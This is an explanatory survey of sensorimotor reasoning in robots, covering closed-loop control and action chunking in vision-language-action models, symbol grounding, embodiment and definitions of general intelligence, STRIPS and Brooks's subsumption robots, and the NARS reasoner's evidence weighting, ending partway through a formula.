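# Sensorimotor reasoning in robots and whether it supports general intelligence

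## What sensorimotor reasoning is and what is asked of it

Sensorimotor reasoning is working out what will happen, and what to do, from learned relations between what a system senses and what it does. People do it when they pour from a jug and slow down as the glass fills. Roboticists try to build the same ability into machines that must turn camera images, joint angles and contact forces into movements of an arm or a hand. Researchers usually contrast it with the reasoning of a symbolic system, a program that applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, usually ones that people wrote. Engineers care about sensorimotor reasoning because robots need it to clear tables or sort parcels. It also matters to a long-running debate about minds, because some researchers hold that general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, needs a body that acts in the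 world.

Being able to describe an action is different from being able to carry it out. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of picking up a glass. An AI system may correctly explain how to do this and still be unable to estimate the glass's mass, grip it stably, notice when it starts to slip, or squeeze a little harder when it does.

### The sensorimotor loop

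The sensorimotor loop is the repeating cycle in which a system senses, acts, and senses what its action changed. In the notation of Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, which most robot-learning papers share, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. At time step $t$ the sensors deliver an observation $o_t$, for example two camera images and the angles of the joints.
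2. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule or network that maps what the robot has sensed to what it does next. It yields an action, $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, such as "move the hand 2 cm forward". (The sign $\sim$ means that the policy may give a spread of probable actions, from which the robot draws one.)
3. The motors carry out $a_t$, and the surroundings respond.
4. The sensors deliver the next observation, $o_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, and the cycle starts again.

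The $p$ in the last step is a property of the world. A robot can learn both a policy, which chooses its actions, and a world model, which approximates $p$ by predicting how the surroundings will change given an action. A robot can do a lot with a policy alone, as Rodney Brooks showed with walking robots that coupled sensing directly to movement.

The formula also implicitly assumes that a single observation contains everything that matters for what happens next. Zeng and colleagues admit that this isn't exactly true, but consider it often reasonable with enough cameras. The assumption fails when a cup is hidden behind a box, or when the weight of a closed carton matters.

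A thermostat also runs a sensorimotor loop, but few people would say it does much reasoning. *Physical AI* describes a continuum from fixed regulators to systems that adapt across changing tasks. It counts a machine with sensors and motors as intelligent only if there is evidence of inference, prediction, planning or adaptation.

### A cup that moves

Suppose a gripper starts 30 cm from a cup and can move 2 cm per step. The robot looks once and plans to move fifteen steps straight ahead and then close the jaws. After step 8, somebody bumps the table and the cup slides 3 cm sideways. The robot carries out steps 9 to 15 anyway and closes the jaws 3 cm from the cup. This is open-loop control, in which no new observation affects a movement once it has begun.

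In closed-loop control, the robot looks before every step and moves up to 2 cm towards wherever it sees the cup. After step 8, the cup's old position is 14 cm ahead of the gripper, so its new position, 3 cm to the side, is $\sqrt{14^2 + 3^2} \approx 14.3$ cm away. The gripper reaches it in eight more steps, for a total of sixteen, one more than it would have needed without the nudge. The robot does not have to predict the nudge or work out what caused it.

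Many current robot policies fall between these extremes. They predict a short run of future motor commands all at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before looking again. If our gripper looks every five steps, it spends steps 9 and 10 heading for the old position and corrects itself at step 11. If the nudge comes after step 12 instead, the chunk that began at step 11 runs to its end and the gripper misses the object. *πR²* (2026) makes the general point that a robot committed to a chunk cannot react to what its sensors pick up partway through.

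Objects that keep moving are harder still. A conveyor belt at 5 cm per second carries a cup those same 3 cm in 0.6 seconds. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a red cube off a belt running at 2.5 or 5 cm per second. The arm was controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements. With ten steps per look, the versions that stopped to compute each new chunk of movements succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that computed the next chunk as the arm moved succeeded in 60 to 75%.

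Many policies work less well when the robot looks as often as it can. One policy that Li and colleagues trained barely moved the robot during the first steps of each chunk of actions. When the robot had to look again after only a few steps, the scene had hardly changed, so the policy predicted the same slow start and the robot never got past it.

Zeng and colleagues trace much of this trouble to the human demonstrators, who pause, hesitate and remember what they have just tried. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may start the pause again each time it looks. To test this explanation, they replaced the human demonstrators in four simulated tasks with programs that acted only on information the policy could also see. The policy then did best in all four tasks when it looked at or near every step. Nothing in those tasks moves on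 its own, but feedback was still useful because the robot made small errors.

Longer memory had a similar effect on real robots. In a task where the robot tips a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy looked every eight steps and succeeded 75% of the time, while a policy with eight frames of memory looked every two steps and succeeded 90% of the time. For sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, the success rates were 80% and 85%. These differences are small, at three trials and one trial out of 20. It is more convincing that, in the pill task, looking every two steps instead of every eight lowered the two-frame policy's success rate from 75% to 50% but raised the eight-frame policy's from 60% to 90%.

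The need for feedback also changes within one movement. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) lets the arm move for longer without correction when reaching for a cube than when grasping or placing it. That fits the cup example, where an early nudge is easier to correct than a late one.

### Where the experience comes from

Strictly speaking, a system learns through sensing and acting when it issues a command, observes the result and changes its later behaviour because of it. In practice, robots also learn from records of what others did, and these records vary in content.

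When a system runs its own trials, it collects triples $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ in which it chose the action, often with a reward attached. It can try actions that nobody has shown it, such as a lower grip or a harder push. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a reward. Li and colleagues used it on the conveyor belt task, with a reward that recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. In the hardest condition, success rose from 0 of 5 trials to 9 of 15. However, their technique steered a frozen policy, so it could only bring out behaviour that the policy already contained. Trials on real hardware can also spill a chemical or break a part, and this damage can't be reset as it can in simulation.

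Demonstrations give the system pairs $(o_t, a_t)$ in which someone else, often a person steering the robot by remote control, chose the action. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy these demonstrations. It can work with few of them; the conveyor task used 60. But a good demonstrator rarely gets into bad situations, so the data contain few examples of how to get out of them. A policy that drifts slightly off course meets scenes it has no example for, makes more mistakes, and drifts further. Roboticists call these compounding errors. One remedy is to add data from trials in which the robot attempts the task and an expert takes over where it goes wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' furniture-assembly task, three rounds of this mostly fixed basic failures such as missed insertions. But where the demonstrator's behaviour depended on hidden memory, the robot still repeatedly lined up the table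 leg without inserting it.

Passive recordings, such as video and text, contain observations but no motor commands for the learner's own body. A model can still learn from them that pushed cups slide and dropped cups fall. *Physical AI* grants that models trained on descriptions, images and videos learn useful regularities about the physical world, but leaves open whether those regularities still hold when the system must intervene with new objects under new conditions. One reason for doubt is that if people in the recordings always push full cups slowly and empty cups fast, a model can't separate the effect of weight from the effect of speed using the recordings alone. A robot could find out by pushing a full cup fast once.

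### The symbol grounding problem

Text raises a further difficulty, which is how the symbols inside a system can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read its output. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates this with the example of learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each word leads only to other words, never to a thing. A classical computer program manipulates symbols by their shape, according to rules. A reader can interpret the result as being about horses, but nothing in the program connects the symbol "horse" to a horse. Grounding is whatever supplies that connection. In Harnad's view, adding all of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help, because it would only add more symbols.

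Harnad's proposed solution is to ground some symbols directly in the senses. A system learns to detect horses and stripes in visual input, and it attaches the names "horse" and "stripes" to those detectors. "Zebra" can then be defined as "horse" and "stripes" together, and it inherits its grounding from them. Someone who knew this definition could recognise a zebra without having seen one before. So only a basic set of symbols needs to be connected directly to the senses.

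In his footnotes, Harnad presents grounding as a problem for models of the mind, and says that if symbols alone produce all the performance an engineer wants, there is no reason to demand that they have intrinsic meaning. He does suspect that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. He also notes there that his scheme leaves out motor skills, though he expects them to be as important as the sensory part. His detectors need input from the world, but his argument does not show that they need a body that moves.

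Bakshi (2026) restates the problem for language models in *What General Intelligence Requires*. A model trained on text learns that "fire" goes with "heat", "danger" and "smoke" without ever having encountered a fire. Philosophers still dispute whether that leaves its words ungrounded.

### Two versions of general intelligence

Whether general intelligence needs a body depends heavily on which tasks count. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for it with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale of generality whose top level is a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. Because both standards are about cognitive tasks, a model that has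 never moved anything could in principle meet them.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that definitions of AGI in terms of "cognitive tasks" seem to leave out physical ones such as walking, and so are not general. (They want to drop the term AGI altogether, partly because they don't think humans are general either.) They also cite a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that does include physical tasks, in which a machine must go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

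That leaves two working definitions of general intelligence. The cognitive definition is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks that a system can complete by taking in and giving out information. The physical definition also includes tasks that require the system to change something in the physical world, such as making coffee. Some definitions are ambiguous between the two. Bakshi, for example, refers to acquiring competence in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information, without specifying what the system is made of. Taken literally, "any domain" includes physical tasks.

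*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that understanding human intelligence requires attention to the human body, but that the general notion of intelligence should leave room for agents with other bodies or none. This caution applies to both versions.

### Useful, sufficient or necessary

Writers on this subject often don't make clear whether they are claiming that bodily interaction is useful, sufficient or necessary for general intelligence. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, call AI with a body "the necessary next step" towards general AI, which could mean that minds require bodies or that laboratories should work on embodiment next. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise more precisely that embodiment is necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence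 Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that embodiment is sufficient but not necessary.

The claim that bodily interaction is **useful** is the easiest to test. One copy of a model would get a period of bodily interaction, another copy would get an equal amount of recorded experience, and both would be compared on tasks that neither has practised. Some tasks should involve no robot, because better grasping would show only that interaction is useful for grasping. The closest animal experiment is Held and Hein's from 1963, which Paolo and colleagues cite. Two kittens on a carousel received the same visual input, but only one controlled the movement, and only that one developed normal vision. This is evidence that self-directed movement matters for learning to see, but we can infer little from it about minds without bodies, since the passive kitten had a body too.

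Interaction alone is not **sufficient** for general intelligence, since a factory arm can weld for ten years without learning anything. A defensible claim of sufficiency must also specify how the system learns, and the evidence for it would be a system that learned this way and became generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan use a more modest definition of intelligence, which requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, but not breadth across tasks.

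A single system that never had a body but fully met the cognitive version of general intelligence would disprove the claim that sensorimotor reasoning is **necessary**. The failures of existing bodiless models are only weak evidence for the claim, because the next model may succeed. Stronger evidence would be a particular ability that such models still lacked as they grew, but that appeared once a model could act and observe the results.

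Any such test also requires agreement on what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues accept a simulated body, Paolo and colleagues count a network router that learns from its traffic as embodied, and Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in physical space. A program that became generally intelligent by managing network traffic would therefore be consistent with the necessity claim under one definition and refute it under another. Here, embodiment means having a physical body with sensors and motors.

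If general intelligence includes physical tasks such as making coffee, a system clearly needs some means of moving a cup. Whether it also needs a body while it is learning is an open question. The direct test would be to train a model only on recordings, then connect it to an arm for the first time and test it in a kitchen it has never seen.

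## How symbolic planners and behaviour-based robots differ

Between 1966 and 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey, which the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* page describes as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It moved around rooms containing blocks and ramps, controlled by large computers over a radio link. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey The Robot*, writes that it could perceive and model its surroundings to a limited extent, enough to plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects.

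Shakey is the standard example of a robot run by a symbolic system. Software turned its sensor readings into logical statements about the rooms, a planner worked out a series of actions from those statements, and the robot carried them out. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, decided this was the wrong way to divide the work and began building robots that had no central description of their surroundings.

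### Planning with STRIPS

Shakey's planner was called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave it a description of the present situation, a goal, and a set of operators, each of which stands for something the robot can do. The description is a list of statements in formal logic, such as AT(box, A) for "the box is at place A" and ATR(C) for "the robot is at place C". (Fikes and Nilsson call this list a "world model", but unlike a learned world model it only describes one moment.)

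An operator has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act. It also has a delete list of statements that may no longer be true afterwards, and an add list of statements that become true. This is the operator for pushing a box from A to B:

```
push(box, A, B)
  precondition:  ATR(A), AT(box, A)
  delete list:   ATR(A), AT(box, A)
  add list:      ATR(B), AT(box, B)
```

A second operator, goto(m, n), requires ATR(m), deletes it and adds ATR(n). Suppose the robot is at C, the box is at A, a lamp is at D, and the goal is AT(box, B). STRIPS works backwards from the goal:

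1. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for logical proofs, tries to derive AT(box, B) from the description and fails.
2. STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would supply the missing statement. It finds push(box, m, B), for some starting place m.
3. The precondition of that operator becomes a new goal, so the robot and the box must both be at m. The box is at A, so m has to be A, and the only statement still missing is ATR(A).
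4. The operator goto(C, A) would supply it, and its own precondition, ATR(C), is already true.

STRIPS then applies the two operators to the description in order:

```
start                    ATR(C)   AT(box, A)   AT(lamp, D)
after goto(C, A)         ATR(A)   AT(box, A)   AT(lamp, D)
after push(box, A, B)    ATR(B)   AT(box, B)   AT(lamp, D)
```

The last line contains the goal, so the plan is finished, but nothing in the room has moved yet. Each operator needs a separate program, which Fikes and Nilsson call an action routine, to carry it out. These routines drive the motors, and the planner has no information about how they do so.

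Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on a description of four rooms off a corridor. It had to plan how to turn on a light switch, push three boxes together, and get the robot to a spot in another room. The plans had four to six steps and took between 66 and 123 seconds to compute, with about three quarters of that time or more spent on theorem proving. In the light-switch plan, the robot climbed onto a box, climbed off, pushed the box to the switch, climbed back on and turned on the light. The plan was logically valid, but the first climb was unnecessary, and the actual robot could not climb boxes or work light switches.

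### Where the plan and the room come apart

Fikes and Nilsson themselves put the statement PUSHABLE(BOX1) in the description used in these tests, and they also supplied the list of doors and every operator. This is the symbol grounding problem in practice. If a task depends on something that nobody made a symbol for, such as a carpet on which boxes stick, STRIPS cannot take it into account when planning.

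Perception then has to keep the statements correct. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, writes that the reasoning program received very selective spatial data from weak edge-based processing of camera and laser measurements. On a very good day, Shakey could plan and push blocks over a period of hours. According to Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, robots of this kind spent much of their computing time perceiving the world and building the model, even though their builders had partly adapted the surroundings to suit them. STRIPS also cannot represent uncertainty, so if the camera software puts the box in the wrong place, the planner treats the error as a fact.

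The room can also change after the robot has looked. In some experiments with Shakey, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. According to Brooks, Shakey did not perceive the move, but might later discover that the block was missing if its current subtask depended on it. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, distinguishes two problems. The world may change while the planner is still computing, or a step may turn out differently from what the planner expected, so that the robot carries out the later steps in the wrong situation. One result, Gat writes, is that somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

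The robot could have avoided missing the moved cup by looking before every step and replanning when something had changed, but that isn't possible when each new plan takes a minute or two. SRI's engineers knew about the problem, and Fikes wrote a separate paper in 1971 on monitoring plans while the robot executes them.

The frame problem is the problem of representing everything that an action leaves unchanged. It is easiest to see in an earlier planner by Cordell Green, which did all its work by logical proof. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explain that every fact in Green's system carries a label $s$ for the situation in which it holds. When the robot moves, a new situation begins, and the system knows nothing about the objects in it until it has proved something. It therefore needs an axiom to say that objects stay put:

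$$\mathrm{AT}(u, x, s) \rightarrow \mathrm{AT}(u, x, \mathrm{goto}(y, z, s))$$

In words, if object $u$ is at $x$ in situation $s$, it is still at $x$ after the robot has gone from $y$ to $z$. The system needs such an axiom for each action and each kind of fact that the action doesn't affect. With ten actions and twenty kinds of fact, that could be close to 200 axioms. After every trip across the room, the system may also have to prove again that the box is where it was.

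STRIPS avoids these proofs by assuming that whatever isn't on the delete list stays true, so AT(lamp, D) remained true through both steps of the plan above. This assumption, along with keeping proof separate from the search for actions, let STRIPS easily find a four-step plan for gathering three boxes, which Green's program had not managed.

But the description stays accurate only if the programmer lists every change an action makes. If a mug is standing on the box, pushing the box also moves the mug. AT(mug, A) is not on the delete list, so the description still places the mug at A. A programmer can add a rule for things on top of boxes, but will then need another for things tied to boxes.

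### Layers without a central model

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the controller into levels according to what the robot should be able to do. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and level 3 builds a map and plans routes. At level 7, the highest, the robot reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. Engineers first build level 0 as a complete working controller and debug it thoroughly, then add level 1 without altering level 0. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones.

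Each layer is a network of small modules that run at the same time and send each other short messages along "wires". The modules share no memory, and no central module controls them. A higher layer can inhibit the output of a module in a lower layer, so that any message the module sends within a set time is lost. It can also suppress a module's input, replacing the usual messages with its own.

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Suppose it comes near a chair:

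1. In level 0, a module called Feelforce treats everything the sonar detects as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. A chair half a metre away pushes four times as hard as one a metre away.
2. Another level 0 module, Runaway, sends a command to the Turn module if the total push is large enough. With only level 0 in place, the robot would simply back off.
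3. In level 1, Wander picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid combines this heading with the push from Feelforce, which gives a direction that bends around the chair.
4. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's command at the input to Turn, so the robot steers past the chair. If Avoid stops sending commands, the suppression runs out and Runaway's commands get through again.

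Throughout, a level 0 module called Collide can still halt the robot if something is directly ahead. The layers don't need a shared description of the room, and the lower layers keep running if a higher one is too slow or produces no output.

With level 0 alone, Allen found an open space and sat there until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 2 running, it picked a far point in the room and detoured around people who walked in front of it. Sometimes faulty sonar readings put its goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall could cancel out and stop the robot. After it had been idle for a few seconds, another module started a search for a new goal, although no part of the robot represented the fact that it was stuck.

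Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, looked for soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent each other no messages. They responded to what the sensors detected, an approach Brooks summed up as "The world is its own best model." One behaviour parked the robot in front of a can. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. To find its way home, it used one set of rules for turning at doorways when its hand was empty and another when it held a can, so the can in effect served as its memory of what it was doing.

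Brooks allowed some internal representation but rejected a central description for a separate planner to use. Maja Mataric's robot Toto, for example, built a map in which each landmark was a small piece of the control network. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the goal landmark, and the signal spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up distances on the way. Toto used the signal that reached its current landmark to choose which way to go next.

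Some behaviour-based robots also learned. An early six-legged robot learned to walk in a minute or two, with about 20 trials per leg. Each leg had its own behaviour, which used the activity of the other legs and negative feedback from a switch on the robot's belly to learn when to act.

### Why the layers stopped growing

Brooks believed in 1991 that this approach could eventually account for all of intelligence, and that thought would emerge without anyone programming it in. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, but pointed out that the same was true of symbolic AI.

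By 1998, Gat thought that the approach had reached its limit with Herbert, whose abilities no later subsumption robot had matched. Brooks and Gat disagree about how well Herbert worked. Brooks reports more than 100 successful pickups but only one run, the last, in which the robot did the whole task. He says its main limit was computer chips that kept coming loose. Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of a flawless complete run.

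Gat quotes an engineering critique by Hartley that helps explain the ceiling on what behaviour-based robots can do. Higher layers interfere with the workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, can force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Sometimes the lower layer should also override the higher one. Hartley tried letting behaviours communicate through the world, as those of the robot Herbert did, but mostly didn't find it useful, because very similar scenes can call for different actions depending on context. Herbert could store one such piece of context in its hand, which either held a can or didn't. A robot that has to fetch three cans and then water the plants needs somewhere to store how many cans it has fetched.

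Sensors can also miss things that a robot could have remembered. Sonar can glance off a smooth wall and return no echo, so the wall seems to disappear. Gat argues that a robot that detected the wall moments earlier can sometimes do better by assuming it is still there.

A planner needs memory to keep track of situations that don't exist yet. STRIPS stored a tree of them. In Brooks's networks, the messages were small numbers, often 8 or 16 bits, and the modules could not freely create new data structures, so any search had to stay small. The same limit affects language use, because to follow "put the box you moved yesterday next to the blue one", a robot has to connect words to objects it can't currently see and to a past event.

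A related weakness appeared in Tooth, a small robot from 1989 with a different layered design. Tooth collected foam coffee cups, and Gat reports that it and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. But somebody had to rewrite either robot's control program to give it a different task, whereas STRIPS only needed a new goal.

### The two approaches compared

| | STRIPS and Shakey | Brooks's robots |
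|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | People write the operators and many of the facts; perception supplies the rest | People write the behaviours and the wiring; sensors supply the present situation |
| Uncertainty | None in the logic: a statement is either in the description or not | Fresh sensor readings replace old ones, so many errors are brief |
| What the system learns | Nothing in the 1971 version | Maps, sensor calibration and when to activate a behaviour, but no new behaviours |
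| Reaction time | A minute or two to plan, hours to carry out a task | Quick enough to dodge people walking past |
| Inspecting the reasoning | Each step has a stated purpose | Engineers can trace signals, but often not the cause of an action |

The two approaches are more alike in the first row than their dispute suggests. Brooks removed the written facts about boxes and doors, but somebody still had to decide that obstacles should repel the robot and goals attract it, and that Herbert should turn left at a certain door. Both sides also wanted their systems to learn. Fikes and Nilsson wanted STRIPS to save its solutions as new operators, with general terms in place of the particular boxes and places, and use them on harder problems. Brooks reports one attempt to produce new behaviours, which used simulated evolution and failed.

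The greatest strength of STRIPS is that its plans are easy to inspect. For example, goto(C, A) is in the plan because it makes ATR(A) true, which push(box, A, B) requires. But this explanation relies on the planner's description, which may be wrong. Brooks concedes that it is often hard to say which of his own robots' behaviours produced a particular series of actions, because several may be active at once or switching rapidly.

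These strengths and weaknesses complement each other, so at least three research groups combined the approaches at about the same time. In the resulting three-layer designs, which Gat describes, a fast controller with almost no memory handles feedback, a sequencer uses a record of past events to choose which behaviour should run, and a slow planner works on predictions in the background. Gat also asks that every behaviour in the controller be able to detect its own failure, so that the other layers can respond. Brooks had dismissed such hybrids in 1991, arguing that they only postponed the reasoning system's limitations a little. In 1998 Gat called the three-layer design the de facto standard.

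### A hybrid for the age of large models

In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, defends a newer hybrid architecture against a newer rival, foundation models. These are very large neural networks that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks, and they include the VLMs and VLAs now common in robotics. Sridharan uses them as one tool among several.

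His architecture describes the robot's surroundings at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the robot plans with non-monotonic logic, which lets it withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicts it. For example, it can assume that cups are in the kitchen until it finds one in the bedroom. The resulting plan consists of abstract actions such as "move the cup to the table". For each action, the robot selects the relevant part of a finer description and reasons about it with probabilities, such as a 10% chance that its grip will fail, while ignoring the rest of the house. STRIPS could not express default assumptions or probabilities.

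One of Sridharan's systems judges from images whether a structure of objects is stable. It first tries to answer by logic from what it already knows. If it finds no answer, or gets a training example wrong, it trains a model on the relevant regions of the relevant images. It also uses the same examples to derive new rules, which it can apply next time without the model.

Another of his systems controls a robot arm as it makes and breaks contact with surfaces, where sudden forces can damage the arm or the object. It learns from a single demonstration to predict the next readings from the sensors at the end of the arm. When the arm meets an unfamiliar surface, the system uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings to correct both the predictor and the settings that determine how strongly the arm responds to errors. This is a fast local loop of the kind Brooks favoured, but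 it relies on predictions, which Herbert did not use.

Like the symbolic planners, Sridharan uses explicit goals, written knowledge and decisions that the robot can explain. He also shares Brooks's view that behaviour depends jointly on what goes on inside a system and on its environment. He gives large language models the narrow role of predicting, from recent tasks in a simulated or real home, which tasks people will ask for next. A conventional planner then works out how to do the current task and prepare for the predicted one, so a wrong prediction should mostly just waste some preparation.

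He argues against relying on large models alone because they don't suit robots' needs. He grants that they are excellent statistical predictors on well-defined tasks, but says they may make arbitrary decisions in truly novel situations. They need a lot of data, computing power and energy, and they learn in large batches, whereas a robot may have to revise a single belief immediately. It's also hard to find out why they did something. His best figures come from agents that have to cooperate with teammates they have never met. His group's system needed 5,000 training examples where other methods needed several hundred thousand, and he reports that it performed better.

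That is good evidence that written knowledge reduces the need for data when somebody is able to write it. The evidence that large models act arbitrarily in new situations is weaker. The papers he cites on how these models generally behave date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are for much older models. All the results for his architecture come from his own group. His direct comparison with foundation models covers household tasks, and he reports no comparison with a VLA on controlling an arm. His robots still start from objects, actions and rules that people wrote, whereas NARS, another logic-based reasoner, can learn such rules from the results of its own actions.

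## A logic-based reasoner that learns from sensing and acting

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is the computer scientist Pei Wang's design for a general-purpose reasoner. Like STRIPS, it works with statements in a formal language, but none of its statements are axioms, which a system treats as true for good. Every belief carries a record of how much evidence supports it, and new evidence can overturn it. Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a NARS has to accept new tasks at any moment, respond in real time and manage with a fixed amount of memory. (He also holds that a system's experience, rather than a body as such, grounds its symbols.)

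Several programs implement the design. The one most oriented towards robots is OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), which Hammer and Lofthouse built to replace an older research version and described in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* (2020). ONA separates semantic inference from sensorimotor inference. Semantic inference deals with what things are. For example, it derives "Tweety is an animal" from "Tweety is a bird" and "birds are animals". Sensorimotor inference deals with time and action, meaning what tends to follow what, and what the system must do to bring something about.

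The basic unit of sensorimotor inference is a link of the form

$$(a, op) \Rightarrow g$$

In words, if event $a$ has just happened and the system performs operation $op$, then $g$ will follow. A STRIPS operator has similar parts, but ONA can form its links from the results of its own actions. Gary Drescher's schema mechanism, an earlier learning system, also tied a context and an action to a result. Hammer and Lofthouse note the similarity and add that ONA never modifies the context of an existing link. If a further condition matters, ONA forms a second, more specific link and compares the evidence for the two.

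### One cycle, in a game of Pong

Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, had ONA learn the video game Pong, in which a bat must meet a moving ball. The commands were "left", "right" and "stop". A bat that has started moving left keeps going until another command changes that. The goal was a hit. Here is how ONA gets from knowing nothing to hitting the ball:

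1. **Sensing.** A sensory channel turns raw data into statements. In Pong, code outside the reasoner compares the positions of ball and bat and sends ONA one of three events: "ball left", "ball right" or "ball aligned".
2. **Sequencing.** A buffer keeps the latest events in order, 20 of them in Hammer's tests. (Newer versions of ONA do this job with a different component.)
3. **Motor babbling.** At first ONA has no links on which to base a decision, so it issues commands at random. Suppose it happens to issue "left" when the ball is to the left, and the ball is soon aligned with the bat.
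4. **Forming a link.** From this sequence ONA forms (ball left, left) ⇒ ball aligned. If it already has that link, it adds the new evidence to the old.
5. **Predicting.** The next time the bat moves left towards the ball, ONA predicts "ball aligned". It has no good way to tell how long to wait before counting the prediction as a failure, so it enters a small amount of negative evidence straight away. If the predicted event does arrive, the positive evidence outweighs this.
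6. **Deciding.** Given the goal of a hit, ONA goes through the links that end in a hit, such as (ball aligned, stop) ⇒ hit. If "ball aligned" has just happened and the evidence is good enough, ONA issues "stop". When several links qualify, the one with the best evidence wins.
7. **Setting subgoals.** If the ball is still to the left and no link to a hit is good enough, "ball aligned" becomes a subgoal. The link from step 4 ends in that event, so ONA issues "left".

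Steps 6 and 7 work backwards from a goal, as STRIPS does, but ONA issues a command as soon as one link fits the present situation, without first completing a plan. The event that follows determines which link applies next. If somebody moved the ball to the other side of the bat, the event "ball right" would make a different link relevant.

All this has to fit into a fixed memory and a roughly constant time per cycle, so ONA also has to forget. A new event from the sensors enters a queue with a priority of 1. The priority falls as time passes and each time ONA uses the event, and when the queue is full the event with the lowest priority drops out. Conclusions get a lower priority than the events they came from, so without new input the activity dies down by itself. Long-term memory ranks its contents by usefulness instead:

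$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{\text{number of uses}}{\text{steps since last use} + 1}$$

An item that ONA has used 20 times, but not for 99 steps, scores 0.2, while one it has used twice, the second time just now, scores 2. This gives new items a chance to stay in memory, but ONA can also discard something it will need later.

### How the evidence is weighed

Let $w^+$ be the amount of evidence for a link, $w^-$ the amount against it, and $w = w^+ + w^-$ the total. ONA uses two numbers to describe the link. The frequency $f$ is the share of evidence that is positive, and the confidence $c$ grows with the total amount:

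$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

To compare links, ONA combines the two into one number, the truth expectation:

$$\text{expectation} = c\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5. It approaches 1 or 0 only as evidence accumulates.

Suppose ONA can try two operations to reach the same goal from the same situation, and each success or failure counts as one unit of evidence. Operation 1 has worked three times and failed once. ONA has tried Operation 2 once, and it worked.

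| | Successes | Failures | $f$ | $c$ | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Operation 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Operation 2 after a failure | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

ONA chooses operation 2 because its expectation is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for operation 1. Operation 2 then fails, its expectation drops to 0.50, and ONA switches to operation 1. A single lucky success can therefore outrank a decent record, but not a very good one such as nine successes in ten tries, which gives an expectation of 0.86.

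Some algebra makes the formula easier to read. It is the same as

$$\text{expectation} = \frac{w^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}}{w + 1}$$

which is the success rate after adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. Hammer presents it as a virtue of the method that it needs no prior probability distribution, that is, no assumption about how likely success is before any evidence comes in. But a statistician who started from one standard prior (the Jeffreys prior) would get exactly these numbers. The assumption is there, even if nobody has to state it.

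The actual program departs from whole units in two ways. Failures usually count for less at first, because of the small negative amount in step 5. Successes count for less when time has passed between action and result. If ONA observes both events with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the pair contributes

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times \beta^{\Delta t}$$

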